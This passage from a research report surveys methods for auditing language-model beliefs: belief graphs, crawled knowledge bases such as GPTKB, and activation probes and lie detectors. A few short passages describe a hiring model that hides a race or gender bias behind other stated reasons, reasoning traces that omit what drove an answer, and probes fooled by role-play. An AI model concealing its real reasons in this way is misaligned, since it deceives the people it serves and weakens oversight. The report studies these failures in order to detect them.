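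Some repairs move even further from the model's beliefs. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree of related claims but treats the model's confidence in each one as noisy evidence about whether it is true. In one labelled dataset, the model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 65% of true statements and 32% of false ones. If true and false statements are equally common, a statement with a score that high has only a 67% chance of being true (0.65 ÷ 0.97). The final result is an estimate of what is true, which is useful for catching errors. But if the model is confidently wrong about the seasons, the method should overrule it, and the result then won't show what the model believes.

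The auditor can meet this objection by keeping the graph as it was before the repair. For the seasons, that record would contain both judgements, their confidences, the rule, and a note that the two judgements and the rule conflict. The auditor can then treat the solver's proposal as a note about which belief is weakest and follow it up with more questions. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) describes a method that suits this use, because it isolates small groups of claims that cannot all be true before removing enough claims to break each conflict. These groups are more useful to an auditor than the cleaned-up list.

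Keeping the earlier graph works well for REFLEX, because it collects all the model's answers before repairing anything. The consistency figure from before the repair, such as 87.0% on the first set of questions, is the one to report for the model, since the 96.1% after repair mostly measures the solver. The effect of BeliefBank's feedback is harder to separate out, because each reminder can change the next answer. An auditor would have to ask every question again without reminders to get the model's unaided answers.

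Developers can also train a model to respect logical rules, so that it doesn't need a separate solver. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes one such method, LoCo-LMs, alongside BeliefBank. The beliefs then belong to the model itself, but the training has changed that model, and an auditor should test it on rules that the training didn't include.

### Where the links come from

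REFLEX asks the model to confirm each link, and an earlier method shows why this matters. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to explain why a statement would be true and why it would be false, then to do the same for its explanations. A solver picked the most consistent set of true-or-false labels. On three tests of common sense and fact checking, the method scored 69.5% to 85.2%, compared with 60.8% to 75.4% for the best of the other prompting methods.

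Maieutic prompting does check the statements. It gives each one a weight that depends on how the model responds to the statement and to its negation:

Weight = (*p* − *q*) ÷ (*p* + *q*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked about the statement, and *q* is the probability it gives to "true" when asked about the negation. If the model gives 0.8 to the distance claim and 0.2 to its negation, the weight is 0.6. If it gives 0.8 to both, the weight is zero, which guards against Macaw's habit of saying yes. The method also cuts off branches that end in a statement if the model gives the same answer to that statement and its negation. This helps the method find the right answer, but an auditor would want to keep those statements.

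GPT-3 does not check the links in this way. In one version, the weight of a link depends on whether GPT-3 is more likely to write the explanation when the prompt says the answer is "true" than when it says "false". In the main experiments, a separate, smaller model decided which statements imply or contradict each other, and every link got a weight of 1. Kassner and colleagues point out in the REFLEX paper that this can produce rules that GPT-3 would reject if asked. The graph would then show a contradiction between GPT-3's beliefs and the smaller model's rules.

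A poorly worded question about links can also mix up consistency and truth. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) gets a whole network from one prompt by having the model rate how consistent each pair of statements is, from 0 to 10. The prompt tells the model to ignore whether the statements are true, but also to give 0 to any pair in which one is true and the other false. "Earth's axis is tilted" and "Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons" would get 0 under the second instruction, although a person could consistently believe both.

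In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) adjust a model's weights until it reverses its judgement of one statement, then check which of its other judgements have changed and draw an arrow to each of those. They also call the result a belief graph, but its arrows record the effects of an intervention rather than the model's own account of how its beliefs are linked. If an auditor reversed the model's judgement of the distance claim and its answer about the hemispheres then changed, the graph would have an arrow from the first to the second.

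The models in this study were small, with around 100 million parameters, and their answers resembled beliefs only to a limited degree. They gave the same answer to a question and its paraphrase 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and 25.8% on another. When they correctly accepted a fact such as "a viper is a vertebrate", they were right about a consequence such as "a viper has a brain" in 85.6% of cases. A model that gets the consequence wrong should also reject the original fact, but the models did so only 16.5% of the time, partly because they tended to call such facts true.

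In a graph of 10,444 factual claims, Hase and colleagues found 1.88 million arrows, about 1.7% of all possible ones. In a second graph, of 8,642 statements, they found 9.71 million, about 13%. They could see no reason why some statements were connected and others weren't, and described the pattern as "essentially random". If changing A changed B, and changing B changed C, then changing A should also change C. This held 67% of the time in the first graph and 24% in the second.

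One explanation is that these models had little organised belief to find. Another is that the intervention was too crude. In a separate test, the researchers changed a model's answer to one question about a person, such as which award she had won, and checked whether its answer to an unrelated question about her, such as where she had studied, also changed. With a standard editing method, only 41% of the unrelated answers stayed the same. An arrow may therefore reflect damage from the edit rather than a dependence between the model's beliefs.

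Links can also be tested without changing the model's weights. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses belief graphs to simulate people whom someone is trying to persuade. Gemini 3 Flash proposes four beliefs related to a claim and draws links between them. A second, smaller model then scores all 32 combinations of true and false for the claim and the four beliefs, and the researchers delete any link that makes almost no difference to the scores or shifts them in inconsistent directions. In an audit, the model under study would have to both propose the graph and score the combinations, or the graph would again combine two models' views.

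### Newer models and larger graphs

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) applies the idea to eight newer open-weight models. Each test gives the model a case file, such as the rules for booking meeting rooms, and about five related questions. For each question, the model says whether a statement follows from the file, contradicts it or is undetermined. It also translates its answers into logic so that a solver can check them together.

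DeepSeek-R1 got 80% of the individual answers right, but only 56% of its sets of answers were free of contradictions. Asking it to reason step by step raised the second figure to 60%, a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question raised it to 63%, and the solver's checks and repairs raised it to 94%. Before the repairs, an average of 1.9 answers per set had to change to remove the contradictions. An auditor could report that number as a measure of the model's own inconsistency.

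These results support the view that good single answers can hide poor structure. However, the case file supplies the premises, so the contradictions may be reasoning errors rather than conflicts between beliefs that the model brings to every conversation. The translations were also wrong in about 7% of the cases the researchers checked by hand.

It's unclear how far increasing model size alone will solve the problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models pass checks of belief consistency more often. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, found no improvement from size alone, though further training on code and mathematics helped. They used multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so that a model couldn't look more consistent just by solving problems better. The models with the extra training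 also made more logical errors, so belief consistency and logical consistency don't always improve together.

Judgements of true or false suit settled questions, such as the cause of the seasons, but they can distort uncertain ones. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about share prices. One model gave 0.4000 to a return slightly below zero, 0.3833 to one slightly above, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. A true-or-false graph would label the first two statements false and the third true, which looks like a contradiction. But it would give the same labels to probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which are consistent.

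Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. This profit ranged from about 0.2% of the amount staked for gpt-oss-120b to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. It rose when the questions linked two companies or several days, which again suggests that isolated questions miss some of the incoherence. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size, and the more closely connected sets were still less coherent. They caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs.

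*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares asking a model for related probabilities in separate conversations with asking for them all in one. Separate conversations are the better basis for a belief graph because they test whether a single set of beliefs could lie behind all the answers. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are in its context, so coherence shows only that it can stay consistent with them.

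A graph built around one question also covers very little of what a model believes. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra, Clark and colleagues (2024) say that belief graphs provide only "disconnected slices" of a model's knowledge. They had GPT-4 write facts that would help answer 854 school science questions, and collected 20,561. Removing duplicates and facts that followed from others left 8,722, and 800 of these were enough to support all 744 answers that their software could prove. The resulting collection comes closer to covering a whole topic. But the prompts asked for facts that support the correct answers, so a collection about the seasons would probably include axial tilt and day length and leave out the mistaken claim about distance from the sun.

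## The case for having a model write out its knowledge as a database

All the belief graphs in the previous section started from material a researcher had chosen. Even Weir and colleagues' large collection began with a set of school science questions. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue that benchmarks, the standard question sets for testing models, have an "availability bias" because they reveal only what an experimenter thought to ask about.

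Their alternative is knowledge materialization. A researcher asks the model for everything it knows about one entity, then about each new entity it names, and stores the answers as triples. In *Epistemic Twins*, Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call this database an epistemic twin, a large approximation of the model's beliefs in a form people can read. They extend the complaint about benchmarks to research that traces a model's outputs back to its internal weights, since those researchers also have to know what they are looking for. In *GPTKB Studio*, they say they want developers eventually to release such a twin with each model, much as many now publish a model card describing its intended uses and test results.

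One argument for extracting a database is that a model's answers about the overall shape of its own knowledge are unreliable. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities, and it answered that it probably knew more about Chinese ones. But a database extracted from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, contained more than three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones. An auditor could also still search the database years after the company had withdrawn the model.

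### How the crawl works

Researchers call the process a crawl because it follows links from one entity to the next, as a search engine follows links between web pages. It has six steps:

1. Choose a seed, which is the first entity to ask about.
2. Ask the model for triples about that entity, including at least one that gives its type, such as "person" or "city".
3. Ask the model which objects in those triples are named entities, such as people, places and organisations, and which are plain values, such as dates.
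4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new named entity.
5. Merge different names for the same thing.
6. Stop when no new entities remain, or at a limit set in advance.

Hu and colleagues started their crawl from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The starting point matters little in a general crawl, because most starting points soon lead to the same well-known people and places.

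Without guidance on how many triples to write, models gave about the same number for every subject, so the prompt includes an instruction to write more about better-known ones. This worked only roughly. Of the 2.9 million entities in the first large crawl, 860,000 had exactly 10 triples and 66,000 had exactly 50, and most of the others had close to one of those figures. Such round numbers suggest that the model was partly fitting its output to a suitable length, so the number of triples isn't a reliable measure of its knowledge.

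The third step filters out ordinary words and phrases. In early attempts, the model treated these as new subjects, and the crawl drifted into translations and facts about language. Filtering them out is hard because the same string can be an entity in one triple and a value in another. For example, "01099" is a postcode in Dresden and also the name of a band.

Merging is necessary because the model often uses different names for the same thing. The first large crawl produced 788,000 names for relations, including "instanceOf", "InstanceOf" and "isA". A program compared the names and merged rarer ones into similar, more common ones, which left 567,000. It merged two entries for people if they had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common.

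Hu and colleagues stopped that crawl ten steps from the seed, so it didn't show whether such a crawl would end by itself. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* tested this with smaller crawls on single topics. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, crawls about ancient Babylon finished in about three hours with roughly 1,700 entities. In Italian, German and French, they were still running after 96 hours, because the model kept generating longer names for things it had already listed, such as "government of Elam during the Babylonian period" for "government of Elam". Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, didn't finish either and produced about 2.5 million triples, mostly made up, so a very large database can be a sign of a malfunctioning crawl. A smaller model, Teuken, kept adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king, which counted as a new entity each time.

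### From GPT-3 to GPTKB Studio

In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) built the first such crawler and ran it on GPT-3. For each entity, they asked the model which relations applied, such as "place of birth", and then asked for the objects of each relation. They had the model reword each relation and kept only the answers that at least two wordings produced. They limited the crawl to two steps from each seed because each mistake could lead to more.

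They also taught the model to answer "Don't know" by giving it example questions that it had got wrong. If it named the basketball player Klay Thompson as Bill Clinton's child, the prompt could include that question with "Don't know" as the right answer. With these safeguards, the share of correct triples one step from the seed rose from 54.6% to 83.3% on 100 test seeds.

An auditor might not want this improvement, because the method may teach the model to withhold some of its false beliefs along with its guesses. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be wrong because it is unsure or because it learned something false, but their method doesn't distinguish the two. They also count any statement by the model as a belief, whereas this report requires a stable tendency, which is a much stricter test.

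Hu and colleagues dropped the separate request for relations from their crawl because it would have been too slow for millions of entities. They called the result GPTKB, where KB stands for knowledge base. Two later versions used stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the third.

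| | GPTKB | GPTKB 1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the triples | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Triples judged true by a model with web search results | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |

The last row exaggerates how much the models improved, because the judging also changed. In the first version, the judge called another 61% of triples "plausible" because the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted them. In version 2.0, the judge also saw a short description of each subject. A companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that the share judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% without these descriptions. Many triples apparently make sense only to a reader who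 knows which of several subjects with the same name they are about.

Version 2.0 has fewer entities partly because it handles names better. Earlier versions identified an entity by its name alone, so the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's film *Munich* shared one entry, while "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" had separate entries. In version 2.0, each entity has its own number, a description and a list of alternative names. When "Munich" comes up as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, a model compares that triple with the descriptions of existing entries, finds no match, and the film gets a new entry. Matching by name alone would have given the eurozone 365 members. Version 2.0 lists 30, still more than the actual 21, because it sometimes lists a country and its government separately.

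A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, made these decisions about names. This matters for an audit because if GPT-5-mini wrongly merges two people, the database will credit GPT-5.1 with a belief it never stated. In samples that Hu and colleagues checked by hand, 98% of merges between identical names and 91% of merges between different names were correct. Visitors to the project's website can open any of these decisions and see the options GPT-5-mini had.

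In November 2026, *GPTKB Studio* made the method available to anyone with a browser. The user chooses a model, a topic, a seed and a language, and can set limits on time and cost. The largest run queried Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, about Germany, starting from Berlin. It finished by itself after 6.3 days and produced 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples.

To check how the tool handled names, one of its developers judged a sample of decisions from smaller runs without knowing which system had made them. The sample had only 61 merges into an existing entity, of which 78% were correct (95% confidence interval 66% to 89%). Most of the mistakes merged related but different things, such as the German word for "sun god" and Shamash, a particular sun god. In one comparison, a more cautious setting raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, but the Babylon database then had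 1,104 entities instead of 662, many of them duplicates. An auditor who cares about individual beliefs should probably accept the duplicates, because a wrong merge mixes up statements about two different things.

The method's main attraction is that a crawl can find errors that people would be unlikely to write a benchmark question about. In a run about San Francisco, GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, stated that the Transamerica Pyramid, a well-known skyscraper, has two wings near its base. They are actually near the top. An auditor would still want to ask the model to describe or draw the building before concluding that it believes the wings are near the base.

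### What an audit of GPT-4.1 found

Ghosh and colleagues did the fullest audit of such a database, examining version 1.5 for coverage, bias, accuracy and consistency. About 1.2 million of its 6.1 million entities are people, far more than are films or companies. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for a general scheme of topics, it gave science, technology, engineering and mathematics their own main branches. But in a sample of 1,000 entities, 60% belonged to the humanities, 23.8% to the arts and 0.2% to science.

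Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign of a serious gap in the model's knowledge, but the design of the crawl could also explain it. The follow-up questions cover only named entities. The humanities and arts are full of people, books and films, while much of science concerns things without proper names, such as heat or gravity. A model with extensive knowledge of physics could therefore still produce a database containing very little of it.

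The evidence of geographical bias is stronger. Americans make up 31.5% of the recorded nationalities but only about 4% of the world's population, while Indians make up 3.6% of the recorded nationalities and about 18% of the population. The database includes many historical figures, so today's population isn't an exact standard, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. Ghosh and colleagues found no comparable political bias. Favourable facts, such as awards, were about equally common for Democratic and Republican politicians, at 0.359 and 0.361 per person.

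The database is easier to misread on gender. It labels 196,000 entities female and 168,000 male, so Ghosh and colleagues mark ChatGPT as wrong for answering that it knows more men than women. But only about 22% of the people in the database have a gender label. In the original GPTKB, female labels outnumbered male ones by 15,000 to 8,000, yet 47% of first names were male and 37% female. The models may mention gender more often when the person is a woman. If so, the label counts don't show whether the models know more women than men, and ChatGPT's answer may have been right.

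About 75% of the triples were true, while GPT-4.1 scores 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the crawl requires the model to generate facts about obscure people and places rather than select answers from a list. More surprisingly, accuracy stayed about the same as the crawl moved to entities further from the seed, which were less likely to appear in Wikidata, a large public database. The breakdown by subject is less reliable. Politics had the highest error rate, with 27.3% of triples false, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the model mirrors polarised debate. But 3 false triples out of 11 would give the same percentage, so the sample may have been very small.

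They also examined 50 triples that they could not confirm. In 32 of them the object was wrong, though often closely related to the right answer, and in 9 the subject was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. The other 9 had a strange relation, probably because the merging program had combined relations that didn't belong together. One of these listed a television series' IMDb catalogue number as its "method". Nearly a fifth of the apparent errors may therefore have come from the crawl's software rather than from GPT-4.1.

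A database also makes it easy to test one rule on many statements. Marriage is symmetric, so if the database lists Ben as Ada's spouse, it should also list Ada as Ben's. Only 16% of spouse triples and 23% of sibling triples had such a counterpart. Some counterparts may be listed under a variant of the person's name, since the earlier versions of the database handled names badly.

To find out whether the crawl had merely missed the others, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse triples without a counterpart and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, no name in 13% and a wrong name in the rest. They conclude that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric, but the test supports only the narrower conclusion that GPT-4.1 often can't recall a marriage when asked about the other partner. It might still accept that Ben is married to Ada if the question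 included both names. The belief-graph methods in the previous section would test this because they have the model judge complete statements.

The audit worked best for estimating when the model's training data ends. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-4.1, and dates in the database become much rarer around then. The database lists 232 deaths in 2024, but fewer than 20 in any month from June onwards. An outsider could use the same method to estimate the cutoff of a model whose developer hasn't published one. Other patterns in the dates have more to do with what people write down. The years 1753 and 1758 stand out in the eighteenth century because Carl Linnaeus published the works that gave many plants and animals their scientific names in those years.

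### What the database leaves out

These databases have several limits, which their creators acknowledge. A database gives only a lower bound on what the model knows, and that bound depends on the prompt. By design, it includes both true and false beliefs, so separating them requires outside evidence, such as web searches or BeQu, a benchmark for the facts that models state. It also describes one model at one time, so a new model needs a new crawl. Cohen and colleagues add that when a fact is missing or wrong, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or their method failed to extract it.

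"Lower bound" fairly describes the database's breadth, since the database can leave out many beliefs, but the term could give an auditor too much confidence in the individual entries. The database can also include statements that the model doesn't believe. Some entries result from faulty merging, and others may be guesses that the model would not repeat, which a later section discusses.

The larger problem for someone auditing beliefs is the kind of statement the method collects. The ten most common relations in version 1.5 include "located in", "occupation", "nationality" and "genre", and none of them gives a cause or a reason. In the seasons example, a crawl would probably reach Earth and record the angle of its tilt. But "axial tilt", "day length" and "Earth-Sun distance" are not named entities, so the crawl would never query them. The mistake about distance would appear only if the model's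 output happened to include it as a fact about Earth, the Sun or some other named entity. Razniewski and colleagues criticise benchmarks for finding only what someone thought to ask. With a crawl, nobody has to choose the topics in advance, but the designers still decide what kind of belief it can find.

Another problem is that a triple joins only two things, so a model recording a relation among three has to put one of them in the relation's name. GPT-5.1 recorded that Chemnitz is 75 km from Dresden as (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km). It might do the same with explanations and invent a relation such as "hasSeasonsBecauseOf", which a search of the 207,633 relations for "causes" would miss. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) belongs to a related line of work that has models write encyclopedia articles, which have more room for explanation but are harder to search and count.

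The databases also don't record how strongly the model holds each belief. BeliefBank stored a strength with each belief, but a triple in GPTKB 2.0 contains only the subject, relation and object, with their names and identifying numbers, so a guess looks the same as a firm conviction. Hu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a crawl could ask the model how confident it was and discard the weakest triples. An auditor would do better to keep them with their scores, since a hospital may need to know that the model is unsure about a medicine. The databases also leave out statements the model rejects. If there is no triple about distance and the seasons, the model may deny the link, have no view on it, or never have been asked.

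Some of this can be changed, because GPTKB Studio lets users edit the prompt and specify which relations they want. An auditor could ask for causes and add the scientific concepts to the list by hand. The auditor would then be choosing the questions, which the crawl was meant to avoid, but only for one topic. The auditor could also let the crawl find the suspicious statements and then build a belief graph around each one. For the Transamerica Pyramid, the auditor would ask what the wings are for (they hold a lift shaft and a staircase) and how high they reach, and check whether the model still places them near the base.

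## The case for reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

Concept maps, belief graphs and crawled databases all consist of text that a model wrote in response to prompts. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no lie detector for language models*, argue that such reports are a poor guide to belief. In a shorter online version, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they suggest that a model's answer to a question about its beliefs probably doesn't come from an internal record of them. The model only has to produce a reasonable answer, given its training. An auditor might therefore do better to look for such a record in the numbers the model computes as it processes a statement.

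People give unreliable reports too, but economists can get around this by, for example, offering someone a choice between a dollar if one statement is true and a dollar if another is, and seeing which bet the person takes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers who have a model's files can read and alter every number in it and reset its memory after each question.

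They also give a practical reason to look inside a model. A model that interviews job candidates could recommend people partly because of their race or gender and then justify its choices in other terms. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raises a similar concern about the step-by-step reasoning newer models write before they answer. If that reasoning can leave out what drove an answer, so can a map of beliefs written afterwards. Chalmers wants researchers to interpret a system's mechanisms in terms of beliefs and other attitudes, and probes are one attempt to do so.

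### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. It recalculates these numbers in a series of layers and uses the result to predict the next token. A token's activations can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so in "The earth is round" only the activations for "round" can reflect the whole statement. Most researchers therefore read the activations at or near the end of a statement.

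Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect true and false statements that people can label with confidence.
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations alone, without seeing the text.
4. Test the classifier on a topic that was not in the training data.

Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

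*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only two activations instead of thousands, the fitted weights were 2 and −1, and *b* was 0. If "Earth's axis is tilted" produced the activations 1.5 and 0.5, the sum would be 2.5 and *p* would be 0.92. If "Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons" produced 0.4 and 1.4, the sum would be −0.6 and *p* would be 0.35. If the model had drawn the distance link on its map, an auditor would have a reason to doubt that the model believed it.

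However, the 0.35 is the probe's estimate, not the model's own degree of belief, and the model may not represent a probability at all. Levinstein and Herrmann explain that training penalises the probe for inaccurate probabilities, so the probe turns whatever information it finds into the probabilities that best fit the labels.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell ran a well-known early test of this approach on OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook. They used a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, and 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. It did well enough on the sixth to suggest that OPT-6.7b represented truth in a similar way across subjects.

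### Finding truth without labels

Labelling requires people to know the answers already. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced the labels with a rule of logic: if a statement is true, its negation is false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), answers each question both ways. For "Does distance from the Sun cause the seasons?", it would feed the model one version that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". It then looks for a probe that gives the two versions sensible probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, by minimising the sum of two penalties:

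Consistency loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²

Confidence loss = (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

The consistency loss makes the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two towards zero. The following values show the effect:

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
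| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe could also get a low loss by detecting which version ends in "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each one, and did the same for the "No" versions. The losses don't determine which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. In their evaluation, they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so a score could never fall below 50%.

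CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt. In the test most relevant to an audit, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS did not get worse, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled, so this evidence that a model can have better information than it writes down comes from a single model. Several of the question sets also asked about things such as whether a film review was positive, which is not much like a belief about the world.

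### What else a probe might find

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods for LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The labelled probes had done well on new topics, but five of the six did worse than chance on the negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the positive versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies. In their later summary of the results, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations.

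CCS failed in a different way. Its linear probes satisfied the logical rule almost perfectly, with losses of 0.002 to 0.004 (the minimum is zero), but were only 53% to 56% accurate, so a low loss doesn't show that a probe has found truth. Some of the more complex probes had learned to detect whether a statement contained a negation rather than whether it was true, despite the step that should have hidden the negation.

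Levinstein and Herrmann think more varied training data would produce better probes but would not remove the underlying problem. People can label only settled, unambiguous statements, and on those statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or appearing in many textbooks. Suppose a probe has learned to detect what most people believe. It would do well on a test about capital cities, but it would also give a high score to the claim that the seasons are caused by Earth's changing distance from the Sun, because that mistake is common. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the model believed the claim.

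The logical rule doesn't rule out such properties either. If *x* is a statement and *C* means that it is commonly believed, then:

P(*x* and *C*) + P(not *x* or not *C*) = 1

"True and commonly believed" thus follows the same rule as "true". Herrmann and Levinstein credit *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) with a similar argument. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that after CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

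Some of the failures may have happened simply because the probes used layers too close to the model's output. Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on the last, fourth-last and eighth-last layers. A commenter on the online version reported that the best probe for a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, used layer 22 of 80, and Burns and colleagues had also found that middle layers sometimes work best.

Later researchers have dealt with negation more directly. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a method from Lennart Bürger that separates two directions in a model's activations:

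Activations = average + τ*t*_G + τ*pt*_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while *p* is +1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, *t*_G, has the same effect in positive and negated statements, but the effect of *t*_P reverses in negated ones. This could explain why the earlier probes did worse than chance. A probe trained only on positive statements would learn roughly *t*_G + *t*_P. For negated statements, truth moves the activations along *t*_G − *t*_P, so if *t*_P is larger than *t*_G, the probe will score true negated statements below false ones.

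*Social Priors* found the general direction in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and left it unchanged while training versions of the model to accept one of four descriptions of the world and reject the other three. Negating a claim should lower its score if the version accepted it and raise its score if the version rejected it. This held in all 12 testable cases. Negation is no longer a good reason to dismiss probes in general, but passing this check doesn't show whether the direction tracks truth or "true and commonly believed".

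### Four criteria for a belief

No single test is enough, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means the representation should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that beliefs are worth attributing to a model because true ones help explain its success. They compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where we would start with statements about whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. The criterion suits a scientist explaining a model's success better than an auditor looking for its mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose establishing the method on true beliefs and then extending it to systematically false ones. A probe would have to work on ordinary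 astronomy before anyone trusted its reading of the distance claim.

Coherence means the readings should fit together. If the representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false. It should also give sensible readings for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same reading.

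Uniformity means that one decoding rule should work across subjects. If high values meant "true" in geography and "false" in arithmetic, an auditor could not read the model's beliefs on a new subject without knowing which meaning applied.

Use means the representation should help determine what the model writes or does. A probe might detect information that the model computes but doesn't use. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* takes up the four criteria in a philosophical discussion of what a representation needs to count as a belief. Its title calls for looking at behaviour as well as mechanisms.

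In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four. They trained linear probes with controls on the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to) and on the outputs of single attention heads (the small components that move information between tokens). To test use, they steered the models by pushing the activations along the direction a probe had found, and observed what changed.

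| Criterion | How Mendozza and Søgaard tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes that separate true from false statements | Strong in large models |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliably changed the models' behaviour |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes tested on other datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training on diverse data | Directions consistent across subjects |

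The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief under some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays, so the steering result matters most to this conclusion.

Steering also answers part of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, because a feature that only correlated with truth in the training data might have no effect on what a model does. But pushing a model towards "widely believed" would probably change its answers too, so a change in answers doesn't establish that a direction represents truth. Steering also shows only that a direction can affect behaviour, and an auditor needs to know whether the model relies on it when nobody intervenes.

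The moderate result on coherence is more of a problem for anyone drawing a belief map from probe readings. If a probe marked both the distance claim and the correct answer about the hemispheres as true, the conflict could be in the model's beliefs or in the probe's readings. For the result on uniformity, Mendozza and Søgaard got consistent directions by training on diverse data, so an auditor who trained a probe only on astronomy should be cautious about using it on medicine.

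Probes work less well when a model plays a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They then tested eight probes from earlier research on the 8,916 responses, which people had reviewed. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to separate right from wrong answers given by the same character. A probe that only has to tell a conspiracy theorist's answers from an ordinary assistant's can succeed by recognising the character.

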